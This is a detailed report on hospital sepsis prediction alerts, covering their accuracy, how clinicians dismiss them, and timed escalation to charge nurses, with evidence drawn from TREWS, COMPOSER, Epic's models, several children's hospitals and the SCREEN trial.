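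Nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or a slow answer, so we can't conclude that a hospital could save lives by getting clinicians to confirm more alerts quickly. Freethink raises the possibility that a team with too many patients answers alerts late and also gives worse care in other ways. The pattern of dismissals suggests that the patient groups differed too. Patients with typical symptoms are easier to diagnose and treat. Patients who are severely ill overall are more likely to have their alerts dismissed, and more likely to die regardless of how the clinician responds.

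The researchers adjusted for illness severity and other factors and excluded patients who already had antibiotics ordered, because their doctors had plainly acted before the alert. But they couldn't adjust for everything a doctor sees at the bedside. A doctor who already suspected sepsis but hadn't yet ordered treatment might confirm the alert and prescribe antibiotics within the same few minutes, even though the alert had changed nothing.

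One bias could make the benefit look smaller than it is. The adoption study's antibiotic analysis included only patients who got antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. This excluded any patient who waited longer because a clinician wrongly dismissed the alert, so the true delay from a dismissal could be longer than 1.85 hours.

The 1.85-hour comparison is also hard to apply to decisions about escalation because it put dismissed and unanswered alerts in one group. It can't show how much of the delay came from clinicians who disagreed with the alert and how much from clinicians who never looked at it. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in the result. Henry, Saria and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, the company Saria founded, which licenses the technology.

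Boussina and colleagues evaluated COMPOSER by comparing all sepsis patients before its launch (5,065 over 705 days) with all those after it (1,152 over 145 days), rather than comparing patients by how their nurses answered the alert. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%. They estimated that it would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, or about 22 fewer deaths.

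The 11.4% is a forecast. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points are a rise that a statistical model predicted from earlier trends and factors such as season, patient volume and COVID-19. Some rise is plausible, because the period after the launch ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. But the actual rate was just below the forecast's 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%, so a slightly different forecast could have made the result inconclusive.

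Both departments started using COMPOSER at once, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Nurses also received training and frequent feedback at launch, which could have improved sepsis care on their own. Of the two hospitals, only the city's safety-net hospital had a significant fall in mortality. Staff at both completed more of the recommended sepsis treatment steps, with an overall rate of 53.4% against a forecast of 48.4%. The researchers didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

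Much of the wider literature has similar weaknesses. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. A review for AHRQ, a US health research agency, found 36 before-and-after studies with no separate comparison group. Randomized evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group.

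That trial is better evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but it compares having an alert with not having one. To find out whether someone should follow up a dismissal, researchers would have to randomize what happens after a clinician dismisses an alert.

### Epic's model and the correct dismissal

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on hospital inpatients in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%.

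One problem was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order adds little. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, says the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

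The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, is a different kind of model that each hospital can tune to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the first version at every site, and it kept most of its accuracy on data from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site. As of August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

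Even a better model produces mostly false alerts when few patients have the disease, and only 3.3% of the visits in that study involved sepsis. In the table comparing the systems, the TREWS predictive value is calculated from Henry and colleagues' counts, and the COMPOSER figures are from earlier testing that Boussina and colleagues cite. The studies defined sepsis differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

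| System | Share of sepsis cases caught | Positive predictive value | False alerts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS, five hospitals | 82% | 25% | 75 |
| COMPOSER, earlier testing | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Epic version 1, four health systems | 60% | 7–14% | 86–93 |
| Epic version 2, same systems | 60% | 13–26% | 74–87 |

The Epic figures count each patient once, however many times the score crosses the threshold. Clinicians may experience the alerts differently, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the second version's positive predictive value by patient and by prediction, using 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. By patient, it was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. By prediction, with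 sepsis having to follow within eight hours, it was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hospitals ran the model silently and hadn't tuned it to their own patients; Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would improve it. Responding to a recent critical meta-analysis, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies it included had tested the first generation of models.

At these rates, a clinician who dismisses most alerts may be doing the job well. An alert can also be accurate and still need no response. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, used Epic's model. Nurses answered three screening questions after an alert. In six months, they answered yes to all three for 237 patients but started the sepsis protocol for only 39. For 182 of the others, the nurse's reason was that the patient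 was already getting appropriate treatment. Software that escalated every case without a new order would have notified the charge nurse mostly about patients already receiving treatment.

At Ochsner, the alert stayed off for 24 hours if a physician answered that the patient didn't have sepsis or a nurse answered no to any screening question. The equivalent period for COMPOSER is eight hours. Wong and colleagues recommend some form of silencing because there would otherwise be too many alerts.

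Tuttle and colleagues simulated turning off a sepsis model's alerts for eight hours after each one and found that the model's ranking of patients got worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its score fell to 0.53, from 0.62 when counted by prediction. Patients who develop sepsis often have an early alert that doesn't count as true because the sepsis is still too far off, and silencing then hides the later alerts that would count.

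The simulation assumes that nobody learns anything from the first alert. On a real ward, a nurse might examine the patient, decide it isn't sepsis yet and keep a closer watch. The danger is greatest when a clinician dismisses the alert without examining the patient, because the dismissal still turns off the warning. A timer like the one on Mrs. Ames's ward would partly reduce that danger. A hospital could also shorten the time that alerts stay off after a dismissal, but that would bring back the repeated alerts.

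### Icons and pages

Clinicians must notice an alert before they can dismiss it. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* (Harrison, 2017) compared two ways of delivering sepsis alerts in a medical intensive care unit at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Real alerts appeared as a yellow icon in the unit's electronic record, while simulated alerts arrived as text pages. Twelve clinicians agreed to acknowledge both kinds by email.

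Clinicians acknowledged 51% of 156 pages but only five of 148 icons (3%). The median response time was two minutes for pages and 274 minutes for icons. The researchers had expected the opposite result, and they had too few responses to icons to test their hypothesis about speed. They stopped the study after two weeks, partly because participants complained of alert fatigue and interruptions.

The comparison was unfair because the pages were simulated and the icons were real. Clinicians who saw an icon also had to leave the record and write an email to get credit for it, so some may have treated the patient without being counted. TREWS also used an icon, and clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts. They could respond inside the chart, and the hospitals had trained them and adjusted the system in response to their comments. An icon can work, but a hospital shouldn't assume that staff will see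 it.

A page looks like the better way to reach a charge nurse, who may have no reason to open that patient's chart. But clinicians who volunteered for the study and got a reminder before each shift still left about half the pages unacknowledged. An escalation pathway needs a rule for what happens when the second person notified doesn't answer either.

### Influence without acceptance

All these studies sort responses into a few categories, such as confirmed, dismissed and unanswered, but a clinician can reject advice and still act differently because of it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians, though for treatment decisions, not alerts. The physicians read descriptions of complicated sepsis cases and chose how much fluid to give and whether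 to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

For all but one of the cases, each physician saw AI advice in one of three forms: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. The advice was often poor. Always following the single recommendation would have meant choosing the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians shown that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians deciding without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

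To see how this happened, the researchers placed the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Compared with their choices without AI, physicians chose a treatment next to the recommended one less often when the recommendation was good and tended to do so more often when it was poor. In the poor cases, these neighboring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". In a log that recorded only whether the physician accepted the recommendation, these choices would appear as overrides, with no sign that the recommendation had influenced them.

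Physicians also chose the exact treatment the AI recommended more often than chance would explain, in 26.8% of decisions compared with 8.0% without AI. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice, so although the AI led some physicians to reconsider, it also led others to make the mistake it recommended.

Sepsis alerts could have a similar hidden effect. A nurse might answer "no infection suspected" and still go back to the patient sooner than planned. If that happens often, dismissals are safer than the logs suggest, and fewer of them need a second person's attention. But an alert gives a clinician much less to adapt than a treatment plan does, and these physicians were deciding about written cases with no other patients waiting. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the same research group had 25 physicians think aloud as they used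 several kinds of AI information on sepsis cases. Each kind affected their reasoning differently, so an alert may not work like a recommendation.

The researchers had expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more room to reason. Physicians who were told which options to avoid chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who got a direct recommendation. Many said they would rather be told what to do than what not to do. A few, mostly in the group with a direct recommendation, said the advice made them think harder about the patient, and one attributed this to feeling "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

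## Timed escalation in a London surgical unit and an Atlanta children's hospital

Some hospitals bring in a second person if an alert is still open after a set time. The closest example of delayed notice to a charge nurse comes from West Middlesex University Hospital in London, although its timer ran for alerts that nobody had acknowledged, not for alerts that a nurse had overridden.

### Ten, fifteen and thirty minutes

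Joshi, Ashrafian and colleagues (2022), in *A pilot study to investigate real-time digital alerting from wearable sensors*, describe how the system worked between May and August 2019 for 50 patients in the surgical assessment unit, which takes newly admitted patients who are acutely unwell. Each patient wore a chest patch that measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes. The software only checked whether each vital sign was outside its normal range, without using a prediction model. Nurses received the alerts on smartphones and continued to take vital signs by hand and write them on paper charts.

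Suppose a patient's breathing rate went out of range at 02:00 and stayed there.

- 02:10. The rate has been abnormal for ten minutes, so the patient's nurse gets an alert.
- 02:25. If nobody has acknowledged it, the nurse gets a reminder.
- 02:40. If there is still no acknowledgement, the senior nurse in charge of the ward gets an alert.

Eighteen of the 50 patients set off 51 alerts: 33 for breathing rate, 11 for temperature and seven for heart rate. Staff acknowledged 27 alerts and left 23 unacknowledged; the remaining one had no timestamp. The mean time to acknowledgement was 154 minutes. The paper gives separate means of 162, 165 and 179 minutes for the three vital signs. These figures can't all be right, because an overall mean can't be lower than the mean of every group in it. But all four are over two and a half hours, in a system designed to reach a second nurse after 30 minutes.

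When nurses did acknowledge an alert, they most often answered that the patient was eating, talking or sleeping (eight times). Six alerts led to a full set of vital signs taken by hand. Nurses took no action on four, found the patient off the ward for three, and replaced the patch's electrodes after two. Staff also monitored patients more often in two cases, referred three patients to a senior clinician and started sepsis treatment for two. The study had no comparison group, and Joshi and colleagues say the sepsis treatment might have started without the alerts.

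At West Middlesex, any acknowledgement stopped the timer, including "no action". On Mrs. Ames's ward, the timer starts when the nurse answers that Mrs. Ames has just been walking. A similar answer at West Middlesex would have stopped it, and the senior nurse would never have heard about the alert. So the pilot provides no evidence of how nurses react when someone follows up on their judgment.

The study by Joshi and colleagues gives some evidence on whether telling a second nurse gets an alert answered. The 23 unacknowledged alerts must have passed the 30-minute mark. If the software worked as described, it messaged the senior nurse about each of them, and nobody acknowledged those messages either. The senior nurse may have gone straight to the patient, spoken to the bedside nurse or missed the message, but Joshi and colleagues don't report which. Some of the 27 acknowledgements may also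 have come only because the senior nurse stepped in, since they arrived on average about two hours after the senior nurse should have been told.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the missing acknowledgements. Nurses may have checked the patient without clicking anything, or may not have known that the click mattered. Using the phone was also an extra task on top of the paper charts. Alarm fatigue seems unlikely to be the main cause, because no more than five patients wore the patch at once. It's also possible that nobody looked at some of these patients, but finding out would have required observers on the ward. According to the paper, staff acknowledged every alert in cases of deterioration or possible sepsis, which is reassuring, but there were only a handful of such cases.

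For *Perceptions on the Use of Wearable Sensors and Continuous Monitoring* (2022), Joshi, Archer and colleagues interviewed 48 surgeons, junior doctors and nurses at the hospital before the alerts went live. One junior nurse mentioned that nobody took over observations during breaks at night. A message to the nurse in charge could help, because a reminder sent to a nurse on a break does nothing for the patient. Most staff welcomed the idea of alerts, and one senior surgeon thought they would give people "more confidence to make decisions". But a junior doctor worried that the system could become a "blaming tool" that recorded every problem nobody had acted on.

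### The longer follow-up

The alerts stayed on in the same unit until March 2020. *Outcomes of Vital Sign Monitoring of an Acute Surgical Cohort* (Iqbal, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) compared 141 patients from this period with 141 similar patients who had worn the patch earlier, when it sent no alerts. The study's dates overlap with the pilot's, so some patients are probably in both.

This time staff acted on 58 of the 78 alerts. The median time to acknowledgement was 111 minutes, and the longest was 2,146 minutes, or nearly 36 hours. The two groups of patients had similar lengths of stay, intensive care admissions and death rates.

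The study was too small to rule out either benefit or harm. The researchers wanted at least 600 patients, but the pandemic ended the work early, and the confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 0.04 to 25 times those of the comparison group. The plan in Iqbal, Joshi and colleagues (2021), *Implementation of Wearable Sensors and Digital Alerting Systems in Secondary Care*, also included time to antibiotics. An alert is more likely to change that than to change mortality, but the published results omit it.

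Many of the alerts didn't need a quick response. Staff started sepsis treatment after five alerts and referred the patient to a senior clinician after three, all eight for heart rate or temperature. None of the 36 breathing-rate alerts that staff acted on led to either step. The patch estimates breathing from changes in electrical resistance across the chest, a method known for false alarms. In a doctoral thesis on the same project, *Characterising clinically integrated remote sensing and digital alerting tools*, Iqbal (2022) reports that 58.6% of the breathing-rate readings were missing. A nurse who distrusted these alerts would have had good reason to delay answering them, and a 30-minute timer would then have passed them on to the nurse in charge.

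Researchers met ward managers and senior nurses every week and told them how long acknowledgements were taking. Obstacles included poor staffing and a sudden change in routine that gave nurses no incentive to take part. Iqbal and colleagues don't mention the 30-minute message to the senior nurse, so the follow-up doesn't show whether it made any difference. They suggest that future trials test alerts that staff of different seniority can act on.

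### Atlanta: an alert that returns until there is a decision

In the emergency department at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, the charge nurse is involved from the start. Software calculates a sepsis score for each child every hour from vital signs, assessments and high-risk conditions. If the score is 8 or more, an alert appears the next time the nurse opens the child's chart. Under the Children's Hospital Association's *Sepsis Huddle Workflow* (2022), the nurse then calls the charge nurse, who arranges a huddle, a short team meeting at the bedside.

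The charge nurse's part is mostly logistics. They find a room if the child is still in the waiting room, and they text the team with a high-priority sound. Meanwhile, the bedside nurse takes a new set of vital signs. The doctor examines the child and chooses one of three outcomes:

- Red means that the child may be in shock. The team moves the child to a resuscitation room and gives fluids and antibiotics.
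- Yellow means that sepsis is possible but there are no signs of shock. The child gets fluids, and the doctor checks again in 30 minutes. If the child hasn't improved, the case becomes red.
- Green means that nothing suggests sepsis, and routine care continues.

The hospital also runs practice huddles, with a checklist that covers whether the charge nurse knew whom to page and how, and whether the team responded in under five minutes.

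According to the Children's Hospital Association's *IPSO Reminders* (2023), the alert returns every 15 minutes until the nurse records the huddle decision or the score drops below 8. If the team is in the middle of resuscitating the child, the nurse can choose "defer huddle", which postpones the alert for 30 minutes without overriding it.

In Atlanta, a colleague tells the charge nurse, without waiting for a timer or relying on the software. The timer only puts pressure on the bedside nurse. The instructions describe no automatic message to the charge nurse if the bedside nurse never calls, so the child then depends on somebody opening the chart and seeing the alert again.

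The bedside nurse also has little freedom to override. One of the workflow's examples of a green case is a child with an ear infection, a fever and a fast heart rate. An experienced nurse might recognize such a case at once, but the doctor still has to make the decision. The doctor has much more freedom, because a green decision ends the alert and the workflow doesn't require anyone to review it.

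*Utilizing Data Trends to Improve IPSO Sepsis Recognition in the Emergency Department* (2025), a slide presentation from Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, reports huddles after 14 of 17 alerts (82%) outside the trauma room. Staff had little trouble reaching the bedside on time, but they sometimes held a huddle without documenting it. Under the 15-minute rule, the alert would then return even though the doctor had already decided, a weakness shared by the timer on Mrs. Ames's ward.

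### Philadelphia: a second look before the huddle

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) asks the nurse to gather more information first. In CHOP's *Epic Sepsis Alert*, the alert fires if a child has two of three signs: an abnormal temperature, low blood pressure or a sustained change in breathing rate. The nurse then does a neurological check and tests how quickly color returns to the skin after being pressed. According to CHOP's instructions for its intensive care unit, the software uses these findings to determine whether the child needs a huddle.

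If the software recommends a huddle, the nurse presses a button that pages the critical care team. The huddle includes at least the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and a critical care doctor or nurse practitioner. For the emergency department, CHOP's *Huddle to Identify Evidence of Organ Dysfunction* lists only the bedside nurse and a senior doctor. Anyone on the team can also call a huddle without an alert.

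This spares the charge nurse from hearing about every child who crosses a threshold, but a hurried or mistaken assessment can stop the escalation before anyone else has seen the child. Atlanta's process protects against that mistake but interrupts more people.

The evidence for huddles is encouraging, though none of it isolates the charge nurse's contribution. Infection Control Today's *New Pediatric Protocol Reduces Missed Sepsis Diagnoses in Children by 76 Percent* (2017) covers a study of CHOP's emergency department, which combined an electronic alert with a huddle and the doctor's judgment. *Time to Huddle* (Lowerre, Silverman and McGehee, 2018) reports 112 huddles, 28 rapid response calls and 14 immediate transfers to a higher level of care in about seven months at a children's hospital in Richmond, Virginia.

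CHOP's intensive care unit also tried a bedside button that set off timed, automated phone alerts to the team until the child had received antibiotics (Woods-Hill, Biedron and colleagues, 2018, *Electronically-augmented Huddle Improved Antibiotic Delivery for Sepsis*). Children got their antibiotics within an hour of the order in 90% of episodes with a huddle and 70% without. As with the nurses' answers to COMPOSER alerts, part of the gap may exist because staff treat obviously septic patients sooner anyway.

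Clinicians can't stop a timer like this by clicking a button or promising to act, but it suits a team that has already decided to treat. A clinician who overrides an alert doesn't think the patient needs antibiotics, and a timer that ran until the patient received them would push the clinician to prescribe them anyway.

### Michigan: a second screen and repeated pages

*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process in the pediatric intensive care unit at C.S. Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan. An automated alert asked the bedside nurse to answer seven questions about the child. If the nurse didn't finish this screen within 15 minutes, the software notified the charge nurse, and again every 15 minutes until the screen was complete.

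A score of four or more out of ten made the screen positive, and the software paged a doctor or nurse practitioner for a huddle. A nurse who was "extremely concerned" could reach four points with that answer alone. A lower score turned the alert off for six hours. So, as at West Middlesex, a nurse who answered that the child probably didn't have sepsis stopped the timer, and the charge nurse heard only about unfinished screens.

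A nurse could also choose "I need more time", which silenced the alert for 20 minutes, five minutes longer than the charge nurse's timer. The paper doesn't say whether this choice paused the timer. If it didn't, the charge nurse could get a page before the nurse's 20 minutes were up.

Sears and colleagues studied two three-month periods, a year apart.

| | November 2019 to January 2020 | November 2020 to January 2021 |
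|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 895 | 925 |
| Repeat alerts | 486 (54%) | 473 (51%) |
| Completed nurse screens | 503 | 532 |
| Positive screens | 40 (8%) | 12 (2%) |

The true rate of non-response in the first period is unknown because the researchers couldn't reliably match screens to alerts. Nurses did not necessarily ignore the other 392 alerts. More than half of all the alerts were repeats, some of which appeared because a nurse hadn't completed the screen properly the first time. Without the repeats, there were 409 alerts, fewer than the number of completed screens.

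The low share of positive screens is also hard to interpret. Many alerts were plainly false. Between 12% and 15% came from routine care such as breathing treatments, and one record showed a heart rate of 531 while a child had chest physiotherapy in a vibrating vest. But nurses may also have given low scores just to get rid of the alert. The paper doesn't report how many children with negative screens later turned out to have sepsis, so we can't tell these two explanations apart.

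Of the unit's 147 nurses, 92 answered a survey. Among them, 72% agreed that the huddle benefited patients and 65% thought the process identified the right patients, but only 45% thought it changed care. Of the 39 doctors and nurse practitioners who replied, 32 said that the huddle usually came after the team had recognized sepsis and started treatment. Even so, 17 of them said that it led to changes in care.

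Sears and colleagues list "repeated pages to charge nurses" among the problems they found, but don't say how many pages there were. If two nurses were each an hour late with a screen, the charge nurse would get eight pages, six of them repeats of the first two. Some pages would be about children already getting treatment, because the screen had no option for recording that.

### The same clinician or another one

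These hospitals used the clock in different ways, and none of them started it after an explicit override.

| Hospital | What kept the timer running | Who got reminders | When the charge nurse heard | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Middlesex | No acknowledgement | Bedside nurse, after 15 minutes | After 30 minutes | Any acknowledgement |
| Atlanta, emergency department | No huddle decision in the record | Bedside nurse, every 15 minutes | At once, from the bedside nurse | A recorded decision or a lower score |
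| Philadelphia, intensive care | No antibiotics given yet | The clinical team | At the huddle | Antibiotics |
| Michigan, intensive care | Screen not completed | Bedside nurse | After 15 minutes, then every 15 minutes | A completed screen |

Whether to remind the same clinician or tell another one depends on why the alert is still open. If a nurse has examined the patient but forgotten to record it, a reminder is better because the nurse can correct the record in seconds, whereas a charge nurse would have to find out what happened. The undocumented huddles in Atlanta were cases like this, and some of the unacknowledged alerts in London may have been too.

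A nurse who is on a break or busy with an emergency can't act on a reminder, but the charge nurse can look at the patient or send someone else. West Middlesex tried the reminder first and the charge nurse second. That order seems sensible when the software can't detect why nobody has answered, but a patient whose nurse is away waits longer for help.

Ancker and colleagues' findings on repeated drug alerts suggest that showing the same clinician an alert again after an override is unlikely to help unless the patient's condition has changed. A second person may see the patient differently. This is the best argument for telling the charge nurse after an override, but it is based on how people behave in other situations, and none of these hospitals tested it. Their experience also gives no reason to assume that a charge nurse will answer a message just because the software sends one.

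Alerts can also escalate according to a patient's risk score. Slides from Vizient (2025) describe a pediatric system that alerts the nurse and a frontline clinician when the sepsis score passes 30, and adds the unit's team leader when it passes 45. If a child is getting worse quickly, the team leader can be alerted without waiting for a timer to run out. But if the score underestimates a child's illness and stays at 45 or below, the team leader isn't alerted, however long the first alert goes unanswered.

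A timer can also apply to the doctor's reply. Under the Children's Hospital Association's *Sepsis Huddle Checklist* (2023), a nurse who is worried about sepsis tells the charge nurse and then pages the senior resident. If the resident doesn't reply within 15 minutes, the nurse pages a more senior doctor. With a rule like this, the charge nurse in the Coverys case would have known when to try someone else.

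## The SCREEN trial: telling the charge nurse at once

In the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, the software messaged the charge nurse as soon as an alert went off, whereas the hospitals in London and Michigan told the charge nurse only after an alert had gone unanswered. The trial was randomized and included 60,055 patients, so it is better evidence on mortality than the before-and-after studies of other alerts.

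SCREEN used qSOFA, which is a fixed rule rather than a learned model. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of the rule's three signs (low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness) within 12 hours. Arabi and colleagues report that 18.3% of eligible ward patients met the rule in the hospitals' records from the year before the trial. Of these, 8.16% died in the hospital within 90 days, compared with 2% of the other patients. The rule picks out patients at higher risk of death, although the researchers assumed when planning the trial that only half of them would have sepsis.

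### Five wards at a time

SCREEN had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts without the alert and ends with it, and only the order is randomized. Arabi and colleagues divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. For the first two months, the software ran silently on all of them, logging alerts that nobody was meant to see. The alert then became visible on five more wards every two months, until all 45 had it. The researchers extended two of these two-month periods to three months during the pandemic.

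The design suits hospitals that plan to introduce a system everywhere anyway. It also avoids a bias that Arabi and colleagues see in many before-and-after studies. An alert may lead doctors to diagnose sepsis in milder cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if no lives are saved. SCREEN compared all patients admitted to the wards, whether or not anyone suspected sepsis. It left out patients with do-not-resuscitate orders and some types of ward, including pediatric, obstetric and cardiology.

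The design's weakness is that most patients without the alert come early in the trial and most with it come late. This trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the pandemic mainly affected patients with the alert.

### Who had to do what

The bedside nurse saw "possible sepsis alert" in the worklist and a pop-up request to notify the patient's medical team and record that a physician had received the message. The protocol gave the nurse no option to answer that the patient didn't have sepsis, so even a nurse who was sure the alert was wrong had to call.

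The physician had more freedom. When the physician opened the patient's file, a pop-up appeared with a request to assess the patient and four possible answers. "Yes" (the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis) turned the system off for that patient for 24 hours, and "no" turned it off for 12 hours. If the physician chose "I am not from the primary team" or "remind me later", the pop-up returned each time the physician opened the file.

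If Mrs. Ames had been on one of these wards, her nurse would have had to contact the surgical doctor at 14:00, even though Mrs. Ames had just been walking. If the doctor answered "no" at 14:10, the system would have sent no more alerts about her until 02:10. With vital signs logged every four hours, the readings at 18:00, 22:00 and 02:00 could all have met the rule without setting off an alert. A nurse might still notice them and call again, but the software would not prompt a second look, which is what delayed notice is meant to do.

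A "yes" turned the alert off for even longer. That makes sense if the team starts treatment, but the researchers didn't monitor whether teams completed the recommended treatment steps.

The charge nurse carried an iPod with a custom app that gave visual and sound alerts. The message went out before anyone had responded, and the protocol describes no further message after a "no", so SCREEN tested immediate notice of an alert, not of a physician's override. The protocol required an acknowledgement from the bedside nurse and the physician but not from the charge nurse.

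The messages were probably not a heavy burden. Based on the trial's totals, each ward with the visible alert averaged about 20 alerts a month, or fewer than one a day. Their number alone would have given a charge nurse little reason to ignore them.

### Dashboards and targets

The ward dashboards tracked response times against targets. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) lists these as 15 minutes for the nurse's acknowledgement and 30 minutes for the physician's. The researchers called the nursing target "overstretched", so they didn't expect wards to meet it every time. Managers could follow each ward's figures in real time, and the ward teams got them every two weeks. The hospitals' administrators and quality departments also took part in efforts to speed up responses.

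These measures pressed people to answer alerts, but not to agree with them. A physician who answered "no" to every alert within half an hour would have helped the ward meet its target. That protects the physician's freedom to override, because managers who looked only at the dashboard would have had no figure to hold against someone who often overrode alerts.

It is less reassuring for patients, because the target rewards a quick answer. The quickest answer is to click "no" without going to the bedside, and clicking "no" also stops the pop-ups for 12 hours. There is no evidence that physicians in SCREEN did this, but the dashboard could not have shown it. To know whether overrides are safe, a hospital has to check what happened to the patients afterward.

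The dashboard was more of a constraint for bedside nurses. They couldn't override the alert, and managers could see how long the ward's nurses took to pass it on. The figures covered whole wards, but when a ward had only one open alert, a manager watching in real time could easily work out whose patient it was.

### How staff responded

Alerts occurred for 14.6% of patients on wards where staff could see them and 17.6% on wards where the alerts were hidden, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The groups may have had different patients. Nurses might also have charted differently once they knew that a breathing rate of 22 would mean a call to the doctor, and Arabi and colleagues list "charting behaviors" among the difficulties of building the alert.

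On wards where the alert was visible, nurses acknowledged it for 73.4% of the 4,299 patients who triggered an alert, and physicians for 72.3%, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises intensive care trials. Its account doesn't include response times.

For more than a quarter of these patients, the bedside nurse never acknowledged the alert, even though the charge nurse had been messaged and managers were watching the figures. Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, though the TREWS papers describe no message to a charge nurse. The two systems counted responses differently, and a SCREEN nurse may have called the doctor without recording it. Still, there is no sign in these figures that telling the charge nurse at once ensures a response.

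Staff also acknowledged alerts for about 12% of patients with alerts in the comparison group, whose alerts were supposed to be hidden. The researchers classified patients by the first ward they entered, but some later moved to a ward with visible alerts, and others were still in the hospital when their own ward started showing them. This mixing would tend to make the alert look less effective than it was.

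Physicians judged that sepsis was present in about a third of cases, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary of the trial's results and discussion. Many of the other answers were presumably "no", so overrides would have been common in SCREEN. The patients whose physicians answered "no" are the group for whom delayed notice would matter, but nobody has reported how they fared.

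Treatment changed modestly. Within 12 hours of the alert, 14.2% of patients with a visible alert had a lactate test, which helps show how severe sepsis is, compared with 10.3% of those with a hidden one. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids for 14.4% of patients with a visible alert and 6.8% of those with a hidden one. They did not order significantly more antibiotics in those 12 hours, which the researchers think was because many patients were already being treated. A night nurse who commented on the trial at Sensible Medicine, a newsletter written by physicians, said that reporting an alert to the residents "rarely makes much difference" because the team is usually already doing what it would do anyway.

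### Fewer deaths, after adjustment

JAMA published the main results in December 2024. The table lists the primary outcome and eight of the 11 secondary outcomes, using figures from Critical Care Reviews. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the visible alert, after adjustment for differences between wards and over time.

| Outcome | Alert visible | Alert hidden | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
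|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |
| Vasopressor treatment | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78–0.94) |
| New multidrug-resistant organism | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.93 (0.84–1.03) |
| Rapid response team call | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0.96 (0.89–1.04) |
| Intensive care admission | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.03 (0.94–1.13) |
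| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11–1.31) |
| Code blue call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02–1.50) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03–1.65) |

The other three secondary outcomes were nearly the same in both groups. The median hospital stay was 3.7 days with the visible alert and 3.9 without it, and average days out of intensive care and off antibiotics each differed by about a tenth of a day.

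In the top row, slightly more patients died with the alert, yet the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower. The crude comparison can hide a benefit if more of the screened patients came when the risk of death was higher. As an invented example, suppose each group has 10,000 patients and screening cuts the risk of death by 15% throughout. Before a pandemic, 2% of unscreened patients and 1.7% of screened patients die. During it, 4% and 3.4% die. If 6,500 of the unscreened patients but only 4,000 of the screened ones come before the pandemic, then 270 unscreened patients and 272 screened patients die.

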